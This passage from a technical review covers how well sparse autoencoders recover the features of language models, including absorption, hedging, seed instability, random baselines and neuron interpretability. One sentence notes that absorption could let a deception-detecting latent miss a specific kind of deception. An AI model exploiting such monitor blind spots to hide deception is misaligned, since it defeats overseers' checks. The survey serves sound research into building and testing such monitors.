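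The two tests also differ in how many features are active relative to the number of dimensions. Suppose all active features have a strength of 1. With 20 active in 100 dimensions, the dot product of the activation with an absent feature's direction is typically about √(20/100), or 0.45, in size. About 40 of the 3,180 absent features would exceed 1 by chance and so look at least as strong as a typical active feature. With 34 active in 768 dimensions, the typical size is 0.21, and almost no absent feature would exceed 1. Korznikov and colleagues argue that more realistic data would only be harder, because the features in their data were independent. That isn't certain, since realistic data might also have fewer active features per dimension.

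### Absorption

Correlations and hierarchies among features cause other errors, which researchers have studied in much smaller examples. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes what happens when one feature implies another. The word "short" always starts with S, so a model that represents both properties has an activation of s + w at this word, where s is the direction for "starts with S" and w is the direction for "short". An SAE with the correct directions needs two active latents here.

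As with "red square", one latent for the combination has a lower L1 penalty than two separate ones. The SAE can therefore change the second latent's direction to (s + w)/√2 and keep the "starts with S" latent off on "short" without making the reconstruction worse. The latent for "short" has then absorbed the general feature, and the "starts with S" latent is active on nearly every word starting with S but not on "short".

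In an artificial test with four features, an SAE recovered all of them when they were independent. When the second feature could occur only with the first, the latent for the first feature did not activate if the second was present.

The same thing happens in language models. In one SAE for Gemma 2 2B, latent 6510 detects words that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81, but it does not activate on "short". Latent 1085 activates instead. Its direction contains about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" component as latent 6510's, but it activates about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount. Switching off latent 1085 had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. After the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from latent 1085, switching it off no longer had a significant effect.

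They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds that other people had released. The Arabic-script latent may be another example, since it missed the prefix "al-" and a different latent activated on exactly those cases. Absorption is a particular problem for monitoring because a latent for deception could pass a test on typical examples but fail to activate on one specific kind of deception that has its own latent.

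### Hedging

Absorption requires a latent for each feature. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) studied SAEs with too few latents. In their simplest case, one latent must represent two features at right angles, and the second feature occurs only with the first. Suppose the first feature is present alone on 30 per cent of inputs, both are present on 10 per cent, and each has strength 1 when present. A latent that points exactly along the first feature has an average squared error of 0.1, because it misses the second feature whenever it occurs. Tilting the latent about 17 degrees towards the second feature reduces the error to about 0.07. The SAE therefore learns a mixture of the two features, which the researchers call hedging.

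In this case a stronger sparsity penalty doesn't help, because the tilted latent is active on the same inputs as before. If two features tend not to occur together, the latent for one includes a negative amount of the other.

To look for hedging in language models, the researchers added 64 latents to trained SAEs and continued training. If an old latent had included part of a feature that now had its own latent, the old latent's direction should shift along the new latent's direction. The old latents did shift this way, more than expected from random directions. The effect was strongest in small dictionaries but also appeared in the largest, which had 65,536 latents.

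Larger dictionaries have less hedging but more absorption. Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption but increase hedging because their first groups of latents are in effect very small SAEs.

### Setting L0 too low

Even an SAE with enough latents can mix features if too few latents are active at once. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) planted five features, each present 40 per cent of the time, so that two were active on average. The first feature tended to occur with each of the other four. An SAE with an average of two active latents (an L0 of 2) recovered all five features. They then started an SAE at the correct solution but set its L0 to 1.8. Training mixed some of the first feature's direction into each of the latents for the other four.

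The reason is again reconstruction error. When two features are present and only one latent can be active, a latent that includes part of both reconstructs more of the activation than one that matches a single feature. In a larger example with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, the researchers compared two SAEs limited to an L0 of 5. The trained SAE, whose latents were mixtures of features, had an error of 2.73, while an SAE with exactly the right directions had an error of 4.88. Anyone who chose between them by reconstruction error at equal sparsity, a standard way to compare SAEs, would reject the correct one.

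Setting L0 too high also produced mixtures, although many latents remained correct. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso think most commonly used SAEs have too low an L0. They propose a way to find the right value without knowing the features. Most features are absent from any given activation, so a clean latent's direction should have a dot product near zero with most activations, while a mixture will overlap with more of them. They therefore look for the L0 that minimizes these overlaps. In the 50-feature example, this was the true value of 11, and for Gemma 2 2B it matched the L0 at which the latents best detected known concepts.

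| Error | What happens | What rewards it | When it gets worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absorption | A general latent is silent when a more specific one is active | Sparsity | Larger dictionary |
| Hedging | A latent includes part of a related feature that has no latent | Reconstruction | Smaller dictionary |
| L0 too low | Latents include parts of other features even though each has its own | Reconstruction | L0 further below the true value |

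### When is the planted answer the only one?

An activation has at most one code with k or fewer active features if no combination of 2k or fewer feature directions adds up to zero. This is because subtracting one such code from a different one that gives the same activation would leave a combination of that kind. Random directions in d dimensions meet the condition as long as 2k is no larger than d. In Korznikov and colleagues' test, 2k was about 40 and d was 100, so the planted code was the only one that sparse.

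That argument assumes that the directions are known. To also determine the directions, researchers need data in which the features vary separately, unlike sentiment and topic in the earlier example. If one feature occurs only with another, as with "short" and "starts with S", the true directions do not give the sparsest description.

Even when the answer is unique, it may be hard to find. Korznikov and colleagues point out that sparse dictionary learning is computationally intractable in general, so no practical method is likely to solve every case. Proofs that a method succeeds rely on extra assumptions. For example, *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) assumes that all features are independent and equally common. It counts recovery as complete even if the latents are in a different order or some extra latents are always zero. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves that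 a modified training algorithm recovers all the features under a particular statistical model, even when there are more features than dimensions.

| What recovery usually requires | How a language model may break it |
|---|---|
| Each feature is one fixed direction, and the activation is a weighted sum of them | Some features need several dimensions, such as days of the week around a circle |
| Only a few features are active at once | Some properties may be present on nearly every token |
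| Features occur in many different combinations, ideally independently | Many concepts imply each other or tend to occur together |
| The SAE has enough latents and the right L0 | Nobody knows either number |

### Models whose contents are partly known

Artificial vectors test an SAE only on the difficulties their designers included. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that real networks may have properties nobody has modelled, and that no one knows how many features to plant or how strongly to correlate them. The vectors also don't come from a network, so no later layers use them. A match shows that the SAE found the factors that generated the data, which is only one meaning of "true feature". *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) notes that researchers usually judge recovery by cosine similarity and don't routinely check each feature's causal effect.

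Models trained on board games are a compromise, because they are real models but some of what they must track is known. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) studied small language models of chess and Othello. The models were trained only on lists of moves, but earlier work had shown that probes could read the positions of the pieces from the activations. The researchers therefore had a list of properties to look for, such as "there is a knight on f3". For chess, 12 types of piece on 64 squares make 768 such properties.

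One of their measures, coverage, finds the latent that best detects each property and averages the F1 scores. A latent that is active on half of the boards with a knight on f3, and on no others, would score 0.67 for that property. The other measure finds latents with a precision of at least 0.95 for some property, then uses only those latents to reconstruct the board in new games. This counts latents that detect common arrangements of several pieces, which coverage would mostly miss.

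Some latents matched recognisable properties, including one for a rook threatening a queen anywhere on the board. Many others only reflected surface details such as particular tokens in the transcript. The researchers warn that both measures depend on their own ideas about what to look for. A model could represent the game in terms that no chess player uses, and an SAE that found those terms would get a low score.

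Makelov and colleagues applied the same idea to ordinary language, using a task that earlier researchers had already traced through GPT-2 small. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", the model should answer "Mary". The earlier work suggested that the model relies on three attributes: the repeated name, the other name and the order in which they first appear. For each value of an attribute, Makelov and colleagues calculated a direction by averaging:

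direction for "the other name is Mary" = average activation when it is Mary − average activation over all prompts

These directions make up the supervised dictionary. To change Mary to Mike, the researchers subtract Mary's direction from the activation and add Mike's. They check whether the model gives the same answer as it does with the activation from a prompt that contains Mike. Unlike cosine similarity, this tests whether the model uses the directions. The supervised dictionary did well, so it could serve as a standard for SAEs.

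For the comparison, the researchers removed one SAE latent and added another. They also measured how much of the activation the removed latent accounted for. Without that check, an SAE with a latent for every combination of names and order could pass by replacing the whole activation.

Basic SAEs trained on prompts for this task preserved the model's performance when their reconstructions replaced the real activations, but editing their latents worked much less well than editing the supervised directions. Gated and TopK SAEs came close to the supervised dictionary. These results are encouraging, but only for SAEs trained on this one type of sentence. Basic SAEs trained on general web text, as SAEs usually are, did worse at both reconstruction and editing.

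This approach takes a lot of work for each task, because somebody has to know which attributes matter and where the model uses them. *SAGE* (Venhoff, Calinescu et al., 2024) automates finding where the model uses them. It takes pairs of prompts that differ in one attribute and estimates, for each connection in the model, how much the output would change if that connection carried its value from the other prompt. The connections with the largest effects show where to calculate the supervised directions. This extended the test to new tasks and to Gemma 2 2B, but a person still has to choose the attributes.

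## Do extracted features hold up in real language models?

Researchers have to test latents indirectly in real language models. If the latents are the network's own features, a second SAE trained on the same activations should find them too, and a larger dictionary shouldn't replace them with different ones. A network with random weights shouldn't yield equally good latents. The dictionary should account for nearly everything in the activations, and changing a latent should have the effect we would expect from its label. A latent can pass any one of these tests without being the network's own feature, so it matters what each test can rule out.

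### Training the same SAE twice

An SAE starts training from random weights, which are set by a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs that differed only in their seed. Each had 32,768 latents, and both were trained on MLP activations from Pythia-160M, a small open model, over the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They matched the latents of the two SAEs one-to-one so that average cosine similarity was as high as possible, once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

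The two SAEs shared only 42 per cent of their latents. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the latents in each had no match in the other eight.

Many of the unmatched latents still looked meaningful. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its label scored 0.865 on detection, although its similarity to its partner in the other SAE was only 0.10. Someone who had trained only the other SAE would probably not have found it. On average, though, latents that recurred in more SAEs had better labels.

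If a latent appears with one seed but not another, the network alone can't have determined it. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE offers a useful way of dividing up the activations, not a universal list of features. Even a latent that appears in every run may not be one the network uses. It could recur simply because it describes the activations compactly, as "red square" would in the earlier example, even if later layers use only "red".

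Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that inconsistency between runs is a problem researchers can measure and reduce. They propose a measure called the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient:

PW-MCC = average of |cos(dᵢ, d′ⱼ)| over the best one-to-one pairing of latents

PW-MCC is 1 when two dictionaries contain the same directions, ignoring order and sign. TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M reached about 0.80. This isn't directly comparable with the 42 per cent, because PW-MCC is an average similarity rather than a share of latents. If 70 per cent of pairs were identical and the rest had a similarity of one third, PW-MCC would be 0.80. Song and colleagues also used half as many latents, took activations from the residual stream and chose the training settings that gave the highest consistency, so the two results conflict less than they seem to.

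Latents that were active more often were much more consistent. Those active on fewer than about 2.4 tokens per million had an average similarity of 0.51 to their partners, while the most common ones reached 0.96. Matched latents also generally had similar labels. A language model rated how close the two labels in each pair were in meaning, on a scale from 1 to 10. The ratings averaged 8.3 for the pairs with the most similar directions and 1.7 for those with the least similar.

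Latents that differ from run to run aren't always wrong. In one artificial test, Song and colleagues gave SAEs 160 latents for 80 planted features. The SAEs recovered the features well, with an average similarity of 0.95, but their PW-MCC with one another was only 0.77. Several latents could match the same feature about equally well, and the one selected differed from run to run.

### Which latents recur?

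Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and counted how often each latent reappeared. About half of the latents had a close match in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, and about one in ten had a close match in 5 per cent or fewer.

Labels for the unstable latents mostly described spelling, and 39 per cent contained the word "substring", compared with 11 per cent for stable latents. Labels for stable latents more often described phrases, grammatical roles or groups of related words. Removing randomly chosen unstable latents did little harm to the reconstruction or the model's predictions, and much less than removing stable latents did, even though the researchers removed four times as many unstable ones to compensate for these being active less often.

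The directions of the unstable latents are concentrated in a smaller part of the activation space that is much the same in every run, so these latents aren't pure noise, either. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that SAEs find the same region but divide it up differently. They reproduced the effect with artificial data in 32 dimensions, where 80 planted features pointed in general directions and 20 lay in a single plane. Latents for the 80 recurred in nearly every run, while those for the 20 recurred only about a quarter of the time.

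More training reduced the unstable share, but it levelled off at about 8 per cent. The design of the SAE made a larger difference:

| SAE design | L0 | Explained variance | Latents found in at least 95% of runs | Latents found in at most 5% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 9.8% |

The oldest design is the most repeatable but reconstructs the activations least well. Paulo and Belrose also found that SAEs trained with an L1 penalty shared more features. Song and colleagues instead found TopK SAEs more repeatable, and noted that their basic SAEs had many rarely active latents that lowered the average.

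A dictionary can be repeatable without losing much accuracy if there is enough compute to train several SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from many SAEs, kept the ones that recurred most often and trained the resulting dictionary briefly. It reconstructed activations nearly as well as an ordinary SAE.

### Changing the size of the dictionary

Researchers choose how many latents an SAE has, and the network's own features shouldn't depend on that choice. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) tested whether SAEs find a set of units that is unique, complete and impossible to split further. The team trained eight SAEs on GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and added latents from larger SAEs to smaller ones. An added latent that lowers the smaller SAE's reconstruction error carries information that SAE lacked. If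 the error rises instead, the smaller SAE already had the information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice.

Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 879 had a close counterpart in the smallest SAE and 657 did not. One of the 657 was active on the phrase "make sure", and its closest matches in the smallest SAE had a similarity of only about 0.3. The smallest SAE also reconstructed activations noticeably worse on the tokens where this latent was active. Small SAEs are therefore incomplete, and a missing latent is no evidence that the model lacks the feature.

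Other latents in the larger SAEs only rearranged information that the smaller ones already contained. Some resembled several latents from a smaller SAE, as "blue square" resembles both "blue" and "square". To see whether such latents could be broken down, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to rebuild each of 49,152 directions. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, space, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. GPT-4o mini, given only the labels of a latent's parts, identified the latent from five options 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

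This is good evidence that making an SAE larger doesn't lead to the smallest possible units, but weaker evidence that "Einstein" is not a feature of the model. The meta-SAE explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions, so part of the Einstein direction may be specific to Einstein. Later layers could also use a combination as a single unit, as in Bushnaq's example of the elephant. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether a single correct set of units exists, and they recommend trying several dictionary sizes for each task. They studied only two language models and no very large SAEs.

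### Latents from a network that has learned nothing

Label scores were the usual evidence that latents mean something, so researchers needed to know how latents from an untrained network would score. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Thomas Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and on three kinds of untrained counterpart. The first had all its weights replaced with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the originals. The second kept the trained vectors for each token but had random weights everywhere else. The third was the model before training. As a control, they also ran the trained model with a new random vector for each occurrence of a token, so the input did not identify the token.

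On fuzzing, the control scored close to chance, while the three random networks scored much more like the trained network. For the largest model, the random networks' scores overlapped with the trained network's. The gap between random and trained networks was wider for the smallest models, which fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that label scores distinguished a trained one-layer model from a random one.

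A random network can yield readable latents because its activations still depend on the text. If a latent is active on one particular word, a label naming that word will be correct and score well. Heap and colleagues found that latents from random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth, while in trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens. The average label score didn't reflect this difference. A latent can therefore score well by tracking something in the text, even if training didn't put it there. The researchers state explicitly that their result does not mean SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in random ones.

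Repeatability distinguished trained from random networks much better than detection scores did. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their procedure on a randomly initialised GPT-2, most of the stable latents disappeared, though latents from the random network could still get high detection scores. This is some of the best evidence that the recurring latents in a trained model reflect something it learned.

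### Partly random SAEs

Korznikov and colleagues, whose artificial data showed that an SAE can reconstruct well while missing most planted features, ran a different check on real models. They kept the trained network and made part of the SAE random. They used three versions:

- A Frozen Decoder SAE keeps its decoder directions at random starting values. Only the encoder learns, so training can change when the SAE uses each direction but not where the direction points.
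- A Frozen Encoder SAE keeps random encoder weights. Training can change each latent's threshold and decoder direction, but not the pattern in the activations that it responds to.
- A Soft-Frozen Decoder SAE can move its decoder directions, but only while they keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values.

The researchers compared these with fully trained SAEs on four measures. The first two were explained variance and label scores. The third, sparse probing, finds the single latent that best separates texts with some concept from texts without it, then measures how accurately that latent classifies new texts. The fourth was editing latents to change a specific fact. For example, giving some of the latents for "Paris" the values they have for "Tokyo" should make the model place Paris in Japan but leave the language of Parisians as French. The editing score averages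 success at changing the target fact and at leaving other facts alone.

The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents on Gemma 2 2B.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The label scores were 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and about 0.87 for the Soft-Frozen one. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match trained SAEs, but they combine the best results from different baselines. The probing score of 0.69 comes from the Frozen Decoder and the editing score of 0.73 from the Soft-Frozen Decoder, and no single baseline matched the trained SAEs on every measure. An edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5 (0 for the target fact and 1 for the others), so the Frozen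 Decoder's 0.55 is poor. Across two models and three layers, the fully trained SAEs had significantly better explained variance in all 30 comparisons, and were significantly better on probing in 21 of 30 and on editing in 20 of 30.

Even so, many of the gaps are uncomfortably small. Probing tests are especially easy to pass because some of the tens of thousands of latents will fit almost any concept by chance.

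These results could reflect a flaw in the latents or in the metrics. Label and probing scores both depend on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines. In two of the three baselines, only the decoder is random and frozen, so the encoder still learns freely. When the encoder was random instead, only about 30 per cent of latents had label scores above 0.7.

The Soft-Frozen directions are also less random than they sound. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a feature learned in training, while the typical similarity for a random direction in this space is 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a Soft-Frozen direction has practically no chance of lining up with an arbitrary feature, but it could still be a noisy version of the right direction.

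They suspect that ordinary SAEs also stay near their random starting points. In one training run, explained variance reached 0.80 after 5 per cent of the training, when most directions had barely moved. But the latents that recur across seeds must move much further than the Soft-Frozen limit allows by the end of training. If two SAEs with different seeds each turned a latent as far as that limit allows towards the same feature, the two latents would have a similarity of only about 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36, and recurring latents have similarities of at least 0.7.

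The result is therefore stronger evidence against the metrics than against the recurring latents, and Korznikov and colleagues call it a critique of evaluation methods rather than of SAEs. But it undermines any claim based only on high scores. They recommend that anyone proposing a new SAE design also train the three baselines on the same data, repeat the comparison with several seeds and report the gap on each measure. Heap and colleagues similarly recommend routine comparisons with random networks. Both proposals work like a statistical null test, in which a score is evidence only if it is clearly higher than the scores obtained when there is nothing to find. Comparison with a random network helps rule out latents that come from the text alone, and comparison with a partly random SAE helps rule out scores that any large dictionary would achieve.

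### What the reconstruction leaves out

A dictionary can only describe the part of an activation that it reconstructs, so its latents and labels will miss anything the network represents in the rest. Leask and colleagues' largest SAE had 128 times as many latents as their smallest, but its reconstruction error was still 42 per cent as large. The last doubling in size reduced the error by only about 6 per cent.

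The reconstruction error does not seem to be mere noise. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) cite earlier evidence that a linear function of the activation can predict much of it. In their own TopK SAEs, 12 to 33 per cent of the variance remained unexplained after they excluded the single direction along which activations vary most.

Coverage also depends on the text used to train the SAE, as Chughtai and Bushnaq warned. Gerasimov and colleagues describe work by Cho and colleagues (2025) in which SAEs trained with different random seeds learned more similar features when the training text was generated by the model itself. This suggests that some of the instability across seeds comes from a mismatch between the SAE's training text and the text the model generates.

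### Massive activations

Delisle and Tan excluded that one direction because it can distort the standard measures of an SAE's quality. Many language models produce massive activations, extremely large values in a few dimensions at a few tokens. These are linked to attention sinks, tokens that receive a lot of attention regardless of their content. In the middle layers of the ten models Delisle and Tan studied, the first principal component (PC1) accounted for between 70 and 99.9 per cent of the variance.

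This makes explained variance misleading. If an SAE rebuilds PC1 almost perfectly, and PC1's share of the variance is w, then

share of the rest unexplained ≈ total share unexplained / (1 − w)

For Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAEs explained 99.96 per cent of the total variance but left 33 per cent of the variance outside PC1 unexplained.

Massive activations also distort the usual test of a latent's importance, which is to set it to zero and measure how much worse the model's predictions become. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 latents that ranked highest on this test had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random.

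To see why, suppose the PC1 part of an activation is 10p, where p is a direction of length 1, and let q be a direction of length 1 at right angles to it. An SAE can rebuild 10p with one latent along p at a strength of 10, or with two latents along (p + q)/√2 and (p − q)/√2, each at a strength of 7.07, because their q parts cancel. If there are enough active latents to spare, a TopK SAE has the same loss either way, and different seeds lead to different solutions. Switching off the first of the two latents leaves 5p − 5q. The model then receives a large −q part that was never in the activation, and its predictions get worse. When Delisle and Tan removed only the parts of the top latents outside PC1, they reproduced 88 to 100 per cent of the damage in the four models they tested.

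An L1 penalty distinguishes the two solutions, since the strengths add up to 10 in one and 14.1 in the other. When a small L1 penalty was added to the TopK loss, the share of GPT-2's top 50 latents that recurred rose from 6 to 95 per cent, with almost no change in sparsity or reconstruction. This may partly explain why SAEs with an L1 penalty were more repeatable in the earlier experiments.

These findings seem to contradict those of Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that unstable latents in GPT-2 hardly matter. The results probably differ because the latents that jointly rebuild PC1 make up only about 1 per cent of the dictionary. A random sample contains few of them, whereas a ranking by importance puts them at the top.

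Delisle and Tan's remedy is to remove PC1 from the activations before training the SAE and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In the affected models, this raised the share of the top 50 latents that recurred from between 4 and 39.5 per cent to between 73 and 99.5 per cent. For an existing SAE, excluding latents that overlap with PC1 from the ranking worked almost as well. Neither method solves the wider problem of repeatability, since only 44 to 68 per cent of all latents recurred even with PC1 removed.

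Not every SAE has this problem. SAEs for two Gemma 2 models, where PC1 was less dominant, had repeatable top latents from the start. Results varied among SAEs released by other groups. For Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs, the error outside PC1 was typically only 2 to 5 per cent higher than the reported error. For Gemma Scope 2, it was about twice the reported error. For Qwen Scope, it was nearly 100 times the reported error, but only if the test included the extreme activations that its developers had filtered out of the training data.

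### Do recurring latents have the expected effects?

Intervening on a latent gives more direct evidence that the network uses it. For example, switching off the Arabic-script latent made the model worse at predicting Arabic script. Delisle and Tan ran a stricter test on grammar, which also required the edit to leave unrelated behaviour unchanged.

A model should continue "The key near the doors" with "is", and "The keys near the doors" with "are". The researchers chose five latents from the top 50 and replaced their values with those from a sentence whose subject was singular instead of plural, or vice versa. To succeed, the edit had to make the model switch between "is" and "are". The model also had to keep its original preference when the replacement values came from a sentence in which only the other noun had changed, such as "door" for "doors".

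| Model | Success with the original ranking | Success after leaving out latents that overlap with PC1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0% | 9.0% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0% | 31.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0% | 4.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 64–65% | 64–65% |

When the researchers used the matching latents from SAEs trained with other seeds, the success rates stayed within half a percentage point. The recurring latents therefore had similar effects on the model as well as similar directions, which is hard to explain if they were accidents of SAE training. The low rates for GPT-2 and Qwen suggest that five such latents capture only a small part of how those models handle agreement. The result for Gemma shows that an SAE can sometimes isolate much more of it.

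## Would neurons or weights be better units than extracted features?

An SAE's latents depend on its random seed, dictionary size and training text, whereas a model's neurons and weights are the same for everyone who studies it, and the network certainly computes with them. Researchers turned to dictionaries such as SAEs because most neurons looked unreadable and nobody knew how to divide the weights into meaningful parts. Work from 2025 and 2026 challenges both reasons.

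### Was the evidence against neurons misread?

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata argued that much of the field, Cammarata included, had misread the best-known evidence that networks tangle unrelated concepts together. Cammarata works at the AI company Goodfire and earlier started OpenAI's neuron-labelling project. The evidence came from InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network with a neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape found in both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article.

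Another famous example was a car feature that seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah thought the network was storing the car feature in a combination of unrelated neurons so that later neurons could read it. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination, and knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1 made sense, which had also caused pessimism. Cammarata retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with later improvements to the architecture, and found 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If superposition occurs because networks have too few neurons, neurons in the smallest versions should have been the most likely to respond to unrelated things. Instead,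 they covered broader concepts. For example, one neuron might respond to many kinds of car, while a larger version would have separate neurons for specific cars.

Theoretical results are more mixed. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) proves, for a simple model of sparse data, that if activations can't be negative, the best code lines up single neurons with the underlying variables. With too few neurons, the best code is distributed across them. Cammarata's small networks seem to have avoided a distributed code by representing fewer, coarser things.

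Cammarata's main explanation for why some neurons in language models seem to have unrelated triggers is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron gradually starts responding to related text during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy" and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Anyone who saw the neuron only after training might think it had two unrelated triggers.

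Cammarata's estimates for language models count poles rather than neurons. In many current models, a neuron's activation is a product of two factors:

a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

Here x is the vector that enters the MLP, and g and u are the neuron's weight vectors. SiLU is a smooth version of ReLU, so the first factor acts as a gate that is close to zero unless g · x is positive. The second factor can have either sign, so the neuron can be strongly positive on some inputs and strongly negative on others. Each sign is called a pole.

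In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, about 90 per cent of poles had one main job, about 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent were not yet understood. By contrast, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 in Bricken and colleagues' ratings, and in OpenAI's project about 1.7 per cent of neurons were interpretable by the most generous measure. But the 90 per cent figure depends on where the auditor stops counting weak activations. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and an auditor could count these as the same job or as several.

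Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and *Media Monitor* reports several doubts about it. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds it interesting but doesn't think it significantly changes the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of how the best models work. Hilton and Cammarata could both be right, since someone can know what every neuron mainly does without knowing how the neurons together produce an answer.

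### Removing the weakest 92 per cent

The essay's technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026), studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model. Each layer of an MoE model has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B also has a shared expert that processes every token.

The researchers first tested how many neurons matter at once. For each token, they set the weakest 92.2 per cent of the activations in the chosen experts to zero, and the model's loss rose by 2.9 per cent. This left the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons, according to *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply that repeats the test on 23 open models.

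The rule left the shared expert untouched. Counting its neurons, the model kept about 18 per cent of those active, not 7.8 per cent. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, the model needed 12 per cent of them to stay within the same rise in loss. That is still a small share, but a small share of a large model is a large number:

| Model family | Sizes tested | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
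|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In Gemma 3, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent as the models grew, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. Explaining one prediction of the largest model could therefore involve hundreds of thousands of neurons, even if each had a perfect label.

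MoE neurons may also look more selective than they are, because an expert receives only the tokens that the router sends it. In two other MoE models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity in those models therefore came from sorting the tokens. We don't know whether this applies to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, because its routing depends less on what the token is.

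The test measures only sparsity. It would give the same result even if the strongest neurons were impossible to describe, so Tigges and colleagues needed other tests to check whether the neurons were meaningful.

### Does each neuron have one role?

Tigges and colleagues study what a neuron does by tracing which earlier neurons drive it on a particular text and which later neurons use its output. They group similar patterns of connections into modes. Most neurons have a single mode or one that accounts for the great majority of their effect. The others have a few, and the researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, such as one for Colorado that has a rare second mode for tornadoes.

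This standard differs from the one that neurons failed in 2023. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* separates several criteria for saying that a unit has one meaning, including that it fires on a coherent set of inputs, has a short description, plays a single causal role or can't be split further. A unit can meet some of these criteria without meeting others. Tigges and colleagues put the causal role first and treat similarity between the activating texts as secondary, so they count a neuron that does the same job in very different texts as having one mode. That is sensible if the aim is to explain computation, but the number of modes must also depend on how finely the researchers divide the patterns, much as the number of latents depends on dictionary size.

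### Predicting a neuron from its description

The researchers also had AI agents run experiments on neurons and describe them in words. They tested these descriptions in three ways.

In detection, a judge model used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95 per cent of the time when the passages where it didn't fire were random text. Such passages make the test easier because few of them are near misses. An accurate judge can also give many false alarms when a neuron rarely fires. If the neuron fires in 1 passage out of 100, and the judge is right about 95 per cent of the passages where it fires and 95 per cent of those where it doesn't, only 16 per cent of the passages the judge picks out will activate the neuron.

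In the simulation test, which is harder, the judge predicts how strongly the neuron fires on each token, and the researchers put the predicted activations into the model in place of the real ones. This repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off. If switching off a neuron did 10 units of damage, of which 8 were repairable, the simulated activations would repair about 5.8. This test is the strongest evidence for the descriptions because it checks the neuron's effect on the model as well as when the neuron fires, but it covers only strong activations. Tigges and colleagues report that neurons have most of their influence above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, so leaving out the weaker ones may matter little for any one neuron. Errors could still add up if someone simulated hundreds of neurons at once.

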